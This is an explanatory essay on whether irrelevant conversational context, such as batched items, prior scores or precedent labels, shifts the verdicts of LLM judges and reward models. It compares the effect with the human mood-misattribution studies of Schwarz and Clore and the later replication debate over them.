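# Does irrelevant conversational context leak into language model evaluations and reward scores?

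## What judges and reward models read, and what counts as irrelevant

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (roughly, a word fragment) that might come next. People first used these models to write answers, and now also use them to grade answers in benchmarks, content moderation and the training of other models, where human graders would be too slow or expensive. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Developers train a reward model on records of human preferences to give a response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several drafts.

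Judges and reward models receive more text than the answer they should assess. Small talk, a complaint or twenty other answers may come before it. Context leakage occurs when this extra text changes the grade despite having no bearing on the answer's quality. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call misattribution, when they treat a reaction to one thing, such as the weather, as information about something else.

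### What goes into the prompt

With the simplest judge prompt, the judge gives a response one score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the question and the response, and instructs the judge to give some reasoning and then a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With a pairwise prompt, the judge reads two responses and decides which is better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the two formats as $LLM(I, Q, R)$ and $LLM(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $Q$ the question and $R$ a response. The item is whatever the judge has to assess, which here is $R$ or the pair of responses.

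Real prompts often include extra material. The template in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes every score level and has room for a reference answer. The study began after the researchers, while grading a financial advice assistant, added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt and the scores of unrelated answers unexpectedly shifted.

Many evaluators give the judge a series of items, either as a list in one prompt or as successive turns of one conversation. They do this mainly to save tokens, because the instructions and rubric are sent once instead of with every item. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) calculates that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per call. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to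 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80%. Six of the eight models tested stayed within 2 percentage points of their one-at-a-time accuracy with up to 100 texts per prompt. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide recommends batching when moderation doesn't need to happen in real time, but warns that larger batches may slightly lower quality.

The saving varies. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), batching made locally run models only about 1.2 to 1.9 times faster, and with ten items per prompt one model returned unusable output for 72% of the items in one task. Providers can also store shared instructions and bill them at a discount on reuse. By the cost formula of Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, if stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, grading one item per prompt costs only 6% of the instructions' length more per item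 than an undiscounted batch of 25. (A provider's "batch" service is something else. Anthropic handles each request in it independently, so the items never meet.)

Evaluators can also have a motive other than cost. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, point out that a review panel reads a slate of proposals together and judges each against the standard set by the others. An evaluator may want this kind of comparison, which complicates the definition of irrelevance below.

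In the usual reward model design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers add a small layer to a language model. The model takes the prompt and response as one sequence, and the added layer computes a single score from the model's internal state at the last token. The model gets no grading instructions and writes no verdict. Training uses only the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

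### Why leakage is possible at all

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single string. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* shows how a template builds this string, with markers for the system, the user and the assistant. The evaluation item is a later part of the same string.

The verdict is then a draw from a probability distribution that depends on every token so far. For a batch, Xie and Alanwar write the probability of the verdicts as

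$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is all the text in the prompt, $y_t$ the verdict on the item in slot $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the verdicts before it. Neighbouring items can therefore act on a verdict by two routes, through their texts and through the verdicts the model has already written about them. A model may learn in training to ignore both, but nothing in the architecture makes it do so. Engineers could enforce separation with an attention mask, which blocks the computation for one item from drawing on the tokens of another. Ordinary judge prompts have no such mask.

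In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the model Qwen3-4B graded a school science answer on its own as correct, with probability 0.97. When the answer was in a batch with 24 others, the model graded it as partly correct, with probability 1.00. In a different batch, the model graded it as correct again. Rewording the instruction did not change the grade in the first batch.

### A condition that can fail

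Write $S$ for the score, $i$ for the item and $c$ for the context. The condition is

$$E[S \mid i, c] = E[S \mid i],$$

where $E$ is the average over repeated runs, because many judges sample their output and can give a different score each time. The right-hand side is the average score in a fresh context, a new conversation that holds only the instructions and the item.

The equation defines both irrelevance and leakage. Context $c$ is irrelevant if the equation holds for the scores a competent assessor would give under the same instructions. When $c$ is irrelevant, any difference between the two sides for the judge's own scores is leakage.

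The competent assessor in the definition must know exactly what the judge knows. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested safety judges on prompts containing slang that appeared after the models were trained, sometimes with an explanation of the slang. The explanation does not alter whether a prompt is safe. If that made it irrelevant, every judge that used it would be guilty of leakage, which is absurd. Context is therefore relevant if it changes the correct verdict or gives such an assessor evidence about what the correct verdict is.

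The condition also applies to each item separately, because an average can hide failures when some scores rise and others fall. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before exam questions. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the same statistical point applies to judges. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy moved by 0.2 percentage points. The average absolute change per question was 4.8 points after a correction for sampling noise, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 15.9 points.

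Requiring equal average scores is still a fairly weak condition, because a context that turned a steady 3 out of 5 into an even chance of 1 or 5 would satisfy it. Xie and Alanwar use a stricter condition, separability: the verdict on an item must be the same in every context, including every position in the batch. Their condition also doesn't use the fresh context as a reference point, because a fresh context gives a convenient baseline, not the true score. After they matched the overall rate of positive verdicts, single-item grading differed from the majority of many batches on 10.4% of items, about as often as one batch differed from the majority of the others (11.0%).

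### Five things a context carries

Ten rejected pieces of code, followed by an eleventh to review, differ from an empty conversation in several ways at once. A shift in the eleventh verdict could come from any of these:

- Earlier verdicts: the string of rejections as such, whatever the code was like.
- Valence, meaning how positive or negative the text is. A dry report of a fatal accident is very negative.
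- Emotional tone, meaning the feeling that the wording expresses. The accident report has almost none. An angry message and a mournful one share a valence and differ in tone.
- Topic content: what the text is about, including the facts of other cases, which can make the item look good or bad by comparison.
- Mere presence or length: there are now thousands of extra tokens ahead of the item, and pseudo-words would supply those just as well.

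Experiments rarely vary one of these alone. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) describes the influence it studies as the aggregate tone of the conversation, but its experiment varied the share of "yes" and "no" answers in the history. It built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so the verdicts and the valence of the content changed together, even if no one in the conversation sounded upset.

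The components can also have opposite effects. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented models with borderline refund and claims requests alongside three similar past cases. On paraphrases of real policies, changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approvals by 41.7 percentage points. With the decisions removed, its approvals were 26.2 points lower when the facts of the past cases supported approval than when they supported denial. An experiment that changed facts and decisions together would have measured their combined effect, which might have been modest.

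### Hard cases

Small talk before a grading request is easy to classify as irrelevant. "How was your weekend?" contains no information about a proof or a summary, so any systematic shift it causes in the scores is leakage.

An earlier turn in which the user sets a requirement is relevant, even if it came long before the item being scored. If the user asked for answers under 100 words, a 400-word answer deserves a lower score than it would get without that request. This matters most for reward models, which should score a response as a reply to that particular conversation. To measure leakage, an experimenter has to change only a part of the history that sets no requirement for the reply, because deleting the whole history could also count legitimate score differences as leakage.

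Earlier correct verdicts are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. If the rubric is vague ("is this production-ready?"), ten correct verdicts show how strict the standard is, and a sensible assessor would use them. They also hint at how many of the items are bad. If the rubric alone determines the verdict, they add nothing. Yao and colleagues told their models to apply written criteria, but their requests were close calls and some of the policies left room for discretion, so a careful person might well follow precedent too. I would therefore not attribute all 41.7 points to leakage.

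For the facts of the past cases, however, Yao and colleagues checked whether that push tracked the right answer. Approvals fell by 24.6 points where the human annotators' consensus was to approve the request and by 23.3 points where it was to deny. If the comparison had exposed real weaknesses, approvals should have fallen mainly in the second group. The intervals around both figures are wide, but this is the right kind of test, because useful evidence should move verdicts toward the correct answer and there is no reason to expect leakage to do so.

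In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge graded an answer from 0 to 5 and saw metadata that included a score presented as coming from an earlier round. The experimenters had drawn that score at random, between 0 and just under 4, and did not tell the judge. The score therefore carries no information about the answer, but an assessor who believed it was a colleague's honest score would be right to give it some weight. Whether the score counts as irrelevant depends on whether the assessor knows how it was produced.

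I think a shift in the grade caused by a random number counts as leakage in the causal sense, but it does not by itself show that the judge reasoned badly. To show that, the experimenter has to state where the number came from and check whether the grade still shifts. The same applies to other judges' opinions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) distinguishes reference information, which may help establish whether an answer is correct, from social cues, which can sway a judge without being reliable evidence of quality.

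Three related, better-known biases can occur in the same conversation as leakage, so an experiment on leakage has to hold them fixed. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as first in a pair. Sycophancy is agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. Few-shot label bias is a pull toward the labels that are most common or most recent among the worked examples in a prompt.

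### How large is a shift?

In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts or rejects 100 answers in fresh contexts, then assesses the same 100 after an unrelated angry message. It accepts 60 the first time and 55 the second. Nine answers change from accept to reject, and four change the other way.

The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, is 13%. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the net shift is −5 percentage points.

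Cohen's $d$ divides the average shift by a standard deviation, so that studies with different scales can be compared. The change is −1 for nine answers, +1 for four and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.36 and $d = -0.05/0.36 \approx -0.14$. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the verdicts themselves, about 0.49 here, and would report −0.10 from the same data. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect. Temkit's headline result is about this size, with a $d$ of magnitude 0.17 and an average shift of roughly five percentage points.

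A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shifts that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For the 100 answers, the interval runs from about −12 to +2 points, which includes zero, so the experiment cannot rule out that the angry message had no effect. With 1,000 answers and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between −7.2 and −2.8 points. In a real experiment, Li and Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject research proposals in sequence. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of −6.4 points with an interval from −8.9 to −3.9. They computed the interval by resampling whole batches because verdicts within a batch are not independent.

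Context can flip many verdicts even when $d$ is small. Xie and Alanwar show why with a simple model in which the judge gives each item a hidden score and accepts those above a threshold, so a small change in score can flip the verdict on an item near the threshold. If the threshold is at the median and context accounts for 1% of the variance in hidden scores, the verdicts under two contexts differ on 4.5% of items. At 10% of the variance, they differ on 14.4%.

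Flip rates also need a baseline, since verdicts can flip for other reasons. A judge that accepts a borderline answer 60% of the time will contradict itself in 48% of repeated pairs, even with no change of context. Xie and Alanwar removed this randomness by always taking the most probable token when models judged harmful comments and school answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction still changed up to 4.2–8.4% of decisions, depending on the model and task, while putting the items in new random batches changed 11–22%. Only the excess over the baseline, 6.5 to 13.3 points, is evidence that the batch mattered, and part of that excess comes from the item's own position in the list.

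## Misattribution in human judgment: the experiments and their replications

Psychologists have looked for similar leakage in people. In the best-known study, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. People in a bad mood gave lower ratings, except when the experimenters hinted at an outside cause for the mood.

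If a hint like that worked on an LLM judge, it would be a very easy fix. But the human evidence for it is weaker than the study's fame suggests, and the later replications mostly tested something else.

### "How do I feel about it?"

Life satisfaction is hard to judge because health, money, family and work all matter, and nobody has a formula for weighing them. In *Feelings as Information*, Schwarz (1989) proposes the feelings-as-information account, in which people take a shortcut by briefly thinking about their life, noticing how they feel, and answering on that basis.

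The shortcut is often reasonable, because a person's feelings about something carry information about it. It goes wrong because people can't easily separate the feeling a thought produces from the mood they were already in. For example, someone who slept badly thinks about their life, feels low, and concludes that their life is going poorly.

None of this has to be deliberate. In their 2003 retrospective, *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore argue that people treat whatever comes to mind as relevant by default. They stop relying on a feeling only when something calls its relevance into question.

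Schwarz expects people to use the shortcut mainly when the judgment is about feelings (such as liking someone), when they have little other information, when the question is too complex to work through, or when they are short of time or attention. In an example from a chapter in Strack, Argyle and Schwarz's *Subjective Well-Being* (1991), the results of the German football team's championship games affected people's satisfaction with life in general, but not with their work or income, where they had clearer standards to apply. By analogy, an LLM judge might show more leakage when it gives a single overall rating than when it checks specific criteria, but this is only a guess from human data.

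Dolf Zillmann's work on arousal transfer in the 1970s anticipated this idea. Someone whose heart is still racing a few minutes after running for a bus may react more angrily to an insult than they otherwise would. According to Schwarz and Clore, Zillmann found that arousal influenced unrelated judgments only when people were unaware of its source.

Clore had arrived at a similar puzzle while working on a theory of attraction, which held that people come to like whoever is around when they feel good, even if that person did nothing to cause the feeling. By that reasoning, employees should all fall in love with the paymaster. One possible reason they don't is that they know the good feeling comes from the money.

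### The rival explanation: memory

A bad mood could also lower life satisfaction ratings through memory. According to the theory of mood-congruent recall, people in a bad mood retrieve bad memories more easily. On this view, they rate their lives lower because they draw on a biased sample of facts, not because they treat the mood itself as evidence.

The two accounts agree that people in bad moods give worse ratings, so that result can't distinguish them. They disagree about what happens when an experimenter changes something else:

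| What the experimenter changes | Feelings as information | Mood-congruent recall |
|---|---|---|
| People learn of an irrelevant cause for their mood | The effect shrinks or disappears | The effect stays, since the memories are the same |
| The mood comes from thoughts on the same topic as the judgment | No extra effect | A larger effect |
| People learned the facts in one mood and judge in another | Only the mood at the time of judgment matters | The mood at the time of learning matters too |

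Schwarz reviews evidence on all three. On the role of topic, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read sad reports, such as one about a case of cancer, and then estimate various risks. Reading about cancer raised the perceived risk of accidents and divorce as much as that of cancer. Clore and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to imagine a good or bad date or vacation and then evaluate an ambiguously described person or resort. The mood of the imagined scene affected the evaluations, but its topic did not.

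To test when mood affects judgment, Clore and Schwarz's group used hypnosis to put people in a good or bad mood before they read about a stranger and chose traits to describe that person. The experimenters then induced a second mood, the same as the first for some participants and different for others, and asked for another judgment. The second judgment followed the second mood, and the mood during reading had no detectable effect on it.

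This evidence counts against memory as the main route, at least in these tasks. Schwarz acknowledges that the 1983 experiments did not measure what people recalled, so the evidence doesn't show that mood left memory unchanged.

The topic test is useful even if language models don't have moods. Suppose a judge model reads a gloomy message about a failed software project before scoring a batch of items. If it then gives lower scores to both code and poetry, the likely cause is the message's overall valence. If it gives lower scores only to code, the message's content probably matters more.

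### A small, dark room

The 1983 experiments tested the prediction about causes. For the first experiment, Schwarz and Clore needed something people would believe could gradually make them feel good or bad. They considered placebo pills, ions in the air and the lighting, then settled on a small, dark, soundproofed room in Clore's basement laboratory. The room had been built for hearing experiments on monkeys, and it had insulation stapled to the walls and a single classroom chair.

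The 61 participants were undergraduates who thought they were taking part in a study of memory for sounds. The session went as follows:

1. The experimenter told some participants that earlier students had complained of feeling depressed and tense in the room. Others heard that it had made students feel elated. A control group heard nothing about side effects.
2. Everyone listened to short piano sequences and tried to memorize them.
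3. During a 25-minute wait before the memory test, participants "helped" with another project by describing a happy or sad event from their own lives in great detail. This induced the mood.
4. They then answered questions about their happiness and life satisfaction, supposedly as a trial run for the same project.

The design favored the memory explanation because participants had just spent a long time recalling something good or bad. If ratings depended on accessible memories, those who wrote about a sad event should have given low ratings whatever they believed about the room.

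Participants who described a sad event usually reported lower satisfaction than those who described a happy one. But when those who described a sad event could blame the room for their bad mood, they reported being as satisfied as people who had not described one. The sad memory was still fresh, yet it had little influence once people had another explanation for their mood.

Among participants who wrote about happy events, the story about the room made no reliable difference.

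### Calls on sunny and rainy days

Schwarz and Clore worried that this procedure was artificial, so they looked for a more natural source of moods. Interviewers telephoned 84 people using numbers from the University of Illinois student directory. They made some of the calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey stretch, and others several days into a new spell of rain.

The interviewer claimed to be calling from out of town. In one version, the interviewer didn't mention the weather. In another, the interviewer asked in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In a third, the interviewer told people that the study was about how weather affects mood. In all three, the interviewer then asked about happiness and life satisfaction, and finally about current mood.

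According to Strack and colleagues, when nobody mentioned the weather, the average of people's happiness and satisfaction ratings was 2.1 points higher on sunny days than on rainy days, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the interviewer mentioned the weather, the gap was 0.2 points.

Mentioning the weather did not change the mood that people reported at the end, but it did weaken the correlation between their mood and their life satisfaction. Apparently people still felt bad on rainy days after the interviewer's question, but no longer took the feeling as evidence about their lives. A study that measured only life satisfaction could easily miss this distinction, because a cue that cheered people up would also have closed the gap.

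These very large effects come from very small groups. If the researchers divided the 84 people evenly across two kinds of weather and three versions of the call, each group had 14 members. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the original effect of weather on life satisfaction at 1.7 points and the standard deviation at about 1.69. Cohen's $d$ is therefore about 1, roughly six times Temkit's headline effect on language models.

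With 14 people per group and that standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval around 1.7 runs from roughly 0.4 to 3.0. The effect of the source cue is even less certain because it is the difference between two gaps, $2.1 - 0.2 = 1.9$ points, and both have sampling error. A rough calculation with the same standard deviation gives an interval from barely above zero to about 3.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with a cue that removed the whole weather effect or did very little.

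### Discounting and augmentation

Psychologists call the rainy-day result discounting, a term from Harold Kelley's work on how people infer causes. When one cause already explains a feeling, people give less weight to other possible causes, so someone who attributes a low mood to the rain is less likely to attribute it to a disappointing life.

The same logic predicts that a bad mood should lower people's life satisfaction even more than usual if they are in a room that supposedly makes people elated. The room should have lifted their mood, so whatever is bringing it down must be strong. Schwarz and Clore report finding this effect, called augmentation, alongside discounting in the room experiment. Augmentation helps to rule out the alternative explanation that any mention of a mood's cause distracts people from the mood, because distraction would weaken the mood's effect whichever story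 people had heard about the room.

An experiment on fear shows both effects more clearly. Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf (1985) showed heavy smokers a frightening film about the harms of smoking, which strengthened their intention to cut down. The researchers had also given some of the smokers a placebo pill. The film had less effect on those who believed the pill would agitate them and more effect on those who believed it was a tranquilizer. The difference persisted in the smokers' daily reports of how many cigarettes they smoked over the next two weeks.

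This example also shows that source cues do not always correct a bias. The fear came from the film and was relevant to the danger of smoking, so a false statement about its source led people to disregard information they should have used. In the weather study, the mood was irrelevant, so discounting it improved the judgment. The cue works the same way in both cases, but whether it helps depends on whether it is true.

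People may be able to discount a mood without being told what caused it. In a study by Keltner and Audrain (1988), participants recalled a sad event, then either named the specific emotions they felt or wrote down where and when the event had happened. Both groups were in a sad mood, but those who named their emotions reported considerably higher life satisfaction. Schwarz suggests that naming the emotions led people to identify what had caused them.

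### Why the cue worked only on bad moods

In both 1983 experiments, the source cue affected only people in the negative condition. Those who called the weather pleasant on a sunny day were just as satisfied as those who had not discussed it.

Schwarz and Clore's original explanation was that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and calls for an explanation. People in a good mood don't look for a cause, so they don't need one when an interviewer supplies it. If that were right, an unexplained bad mood should also take up attention and make people worse at other tasks. Bless, Bohner and colleagues tested this with strong and weak persuasive arguments, expecting sad participants to process them less carefully, but sad participants processed them more carefully than happy ones. Schwarz and Clore later conceded that their early thinking about how moods direct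 attention needed revision.

Alternatively, the sunny days may not have raised satisfaction, in which case people had nothing to discount. Simonsohn interprets the original bar chart as showing that rainy days lowered ratings and the first sunny days of spring did not raise them. The study had no days of neutral weather, so it cannot settle the question. Tests on language models should therefore try source cues with both positive and negative contexts, and include a neutral one.

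### When the shift goes the other way

Feelings as information predicts that judgments shift toward the valence of the mood (assimilation). Some of the same researchers also found shifts away from it (contrast). In a 1987 experiment that Strack and colleagues describe, participants sat either in a friendly office or in a small, dirty laboratory that was hot, noisy and smelly. They then rated their lives and their housing on 11-point scales.

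| | Pleasant room | Unpleasant room |
|---|---|---|
| Life in general | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Own housing | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The unpleasant laboratory room made people less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing. They seem to have relied on their mood to judge their lives as a whole. They compared their housing with the laboratory, which made their own rooms look good.

How people recall a past event also affects how they rate their lives. In another experiment, people who described an event in vivid detail rated their lives at 9.1 if it was positive and 7.9 if it was negative. Those who described it only briefly showed the reverse pattern, with ratings of 6.8 after positive events and 8.4 after negative ones. The short descriptions did not change people's moods, so people probably used the event only as a comparison for their current lives.

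The criteria people use to judge something can also reverse the effect of a feeling. When Leonard Martin and colleagues asked people how well a sad story had succeeded in making them sad, happy participants rated it as less successful. Schwarz and Clore suggest that the participants' good mood still made the story seem more enjoyable, but this counted against it as a sad story.

Specific emotions, unlike moods, usually have a known cause. Schwarz therefore expects them to affect unrelated judgments less than moods do, at least until people are no longer aware of the cause. An emotion's influence also depends on the question. In work by Gallagher and Clore (1985), hypnotically induced fear raised judgments of risk but not of blame, while anger raised judgments of blame but not of risk. Both emotions are negative, so valence alone could not predict this difference.

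### Does the weather matter at all?

The telephone study combines three claims: weather affects life satisfaction, mood affects life satisfaction, and a source cue removes the effect of mood. Any of them could be true without the others. Most of the replication debate has been about the first claim.

Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to life satisfaction answers in an Australian household survey. Simonsohn reports that the effect was "basically zero" across 90,000 observations. Lucas and Lawless also found no effect in an American sample of about a million people. If the 90,000 answers were independent and split evenly between sunny and rainy days, a difference of about 0.02 points would be statistically significant. The real threshold is higher, because people in the same place share the same weather and many respondents answered in several years, but it is still far below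 1.7 points.

Surveys like these differ from the original study in several ways, and Simonsohn considers whether the differences could explain the result.

Schwarz and Clore picked days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect, whereas the surveys covered the whole year. But in the original data the effect came from rainy days that followed other rainy days, and such days are common in any survey. Lucas and Lawless also found no larger effects on unseasonable days or on days that differed from the recent weather.

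Survey respondents also answered many other questions before the one on life satisfaction, and may already have attributed their mood to one of those. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had been awake for hours before the phone call and had presumably already made many judgments about friends and classes. This reply is decent but not decisive, because he admits that a mood might regain its influence after a break, and a long questionnaire has no break.

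The standard deviation was lower in the Australian data, 1.52 against 1.69, so the more varied population did not give noisier answers, which could have hidden a real effect. The survey also followed the same people over time, so the researchers could remove stable differences between individuals, which accounted for half of the variance.

The size of the original effect is perhaps the best reason to doubt it. Simonsohn compares the 1.7 points with the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale, and rain should not matter more than that.

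Some large studies did find an effect. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, used two Canadian health surveys and found a statistically significant effect, which was stronger among women and people in poor health. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier* describes another large study that linked sunshine on the day of the interview to higher life satisfaction. Sunshine after the interview had no such link, which suggests that the result is not just a seasonal trend. However, the weather may affect people's willingness to be interviewed.

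These findings are compatible with the near-zero results, because very large samples can detect differences too small to matter. Sunshine may well have a small effect, but one as large as Schwarz and Clore reported, more than a point on a ten-point scale, almost certainly does not exist in ordinary conditions.

### What happened to mood and the source cue

In a 2013 email reported by Simonsohn, Schwarz responded to the replications by saying that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, not about weather or life satisfaction. The surveys did not measure mood, but Simonsohn answers that one can test whether rain affects happiness without measuring it. He also says that the failed replications do not refute the mood-as-information theory.

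The experiments used weather only as a way to vary mood, and it seems to have little effect on mood. *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) notes that temperature, rain and humidity barely change people's moods, although most people are convinced that weather affects how they feel. If a sunny day raises mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, then the sunny day raises satisfaction by $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ standard deviations, or about 0.05 points in the Australian survey. Mood could therefore have a sizable influence on satisfaction even if weather appeared almost irrelevant.

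Experiments that induce moods directly are a better test, and they have also given the original claim little support. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine direct and conceptual replications of earlier mood studies, with larger samples than the originals. Most found no significant effect on judgments of life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than in the earlier work. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* argues from survey data that life satisfaction ratings are too reliable and valid for people to base them mainly on their current mood. Mood could still have a modest influence on individual answers.

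The source cue is harder to assess because the large weather surveys did not vary whether respondents thought about the weather before they answered. The direct support comes from the two 1983 experiments, with about 10 and 14 people per group, and from related studies such as the one on smokers. Other experiments suggest that awareness of an influence sometimes makes people overcorrect for it. Discounting is still plausible and has some experimental support, but the evidence does not justify expecting a cue to remove an effect as neatly as the drop from 2.1 points to 0.2 implies.

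The doubts about mood also make the cue harder to study. If the mood induction is too weak to affect judgments, a cued group and a neutral group can give the same ratings whether or not the cue works. Researchers therefore have to show that the context changes judgments without the cue, and then measure how much less it changes them with the cue, using the same items and comparable groups.

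## Earlier scores and other judges' opinions shown to the judge

An earlier score in a judge's prompt can influence its rating more directly than rain influences how people rate their lives. Rain has to change their mood first, while the earlier score is already a rating on the scale the judge is about to use. Ordinary engineering can put old scores in the prompt, as when a program asks a model to revise an answer until a judge passes it and leaves the previous score in the judge's prompt each time.

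Psychologists call this influence "anchoring" when it occurs in people. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed about 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed about 45%.

### A random score above the answer

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* looks for a similar effect in eight judge models. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, divided equally between summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. The judges then scored these fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

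1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. It also had a notice that the answer was a revision.
3. It had the revision notice, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

All the prior scores were below the pass mark because an answer that passes would not normally be revised again. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

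The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
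| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals for the score lie below zero, two of them only just. The researchers computed them by resampling tasks, because a hundred repeats on one text give a precise average for that text only. Claude's interval is wide because its shift varied a lot between texts.

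The effect on pass rates depends on how many scores were already close to 4. Scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B shifted by similar amounts, but Qwen's pass rate fell almost three times as far. The two increases at the bottom of the table could be due to chance.

Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.05 for code review, 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. The code review result fits the guess, from the human studies, that clear criteria reduce leakage. But factual answers also have fairly clear criteria, and their scores fell the most. With only five texts of each type, I wouldn't conclude much from either result.

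The drop in scores can't be due only to good answers starting near the top of the scale, where they have little room to rise. The researchers checked the 60 pairs of judge and text whose average score without metadata was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these pairs, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

### Does the number itself matter?

The third condition added several things at once, so the shifts in the table are not the effect of the prior score alone. The experiment had no condition with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score, which would have isolated the score's effect. The researchers did test whether the size of the prior score made a difference.

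This test used GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, chosen because the effect there was strong. At temperature zero, the average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. The notice alone produced almost a third of the drop.

The researchers also recorded the probability GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of the score. Adding the full metadata cut the probability of "5" from 0.926 to roughly zero and raised that of "4" from 0.074 to roughly one. Once the metadata was present, changing the prior score from 1.0 to 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 barely changed these probabilities, which the paper calls a threshold-like pattern.

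The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks. An average of 4.36 means GPT-4.1 was writing decimals, and the probability of the first digit can't show whether those decimals changed with the prior score. On a separate summarization task, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each extra point of prior score.

A simple model of averaging fits both tasks. Suppose the judge mixes its own score $o$ with the prior score $p$:

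$$s = (1-w)\,o + w\,p.$$

The weight $w$ is then the slope, 0.267 on the summarization task. GPT-4.1 scored that text 4.245 without metadata, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475, so the predicted drop is $0.267 \times (4.245 - 2.475) \approx 0.47$, compared with an actual drop of 0.43. On the creative writing task, a weight of 0.25 would give scores from 4.0 to 4.7 as the prior score rose from 1.0 to 3.9. All of these scores start with 4, so the first digit would look just as flat.

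This means the first-digit probabilities can't rule out a gradual response to the number. It doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 averages, particularly since the revision notice explains some of the drop on the creative task. The researchers tested three Llama models in the same way, and only the smallest showed a weak version of GPT-4.1's shift.

A test with high prior scores would help show whether judges average the prior score with their own assessment or the metadata simply makes them harsher. Averaging should raise the scores of mediocre answers, while added harshness should lower those scores even when the prior score is high.

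### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had matched 49.66% of these labels.

GPT-4.1 reclassified the 222 samples that the older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.62% of them without metadata, 22.97% with a revision notice, and only 11.26% when the prompt included the older classifier's wrong label. Including that label also raised the share of samples on which GPT-4.1 repeated it from 65.77% to 81.53%.

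For the 219 samples that the older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers randomly picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 samples it had labelled correctly without metadata, it switched 17 to the wrong label shown in the prompt.

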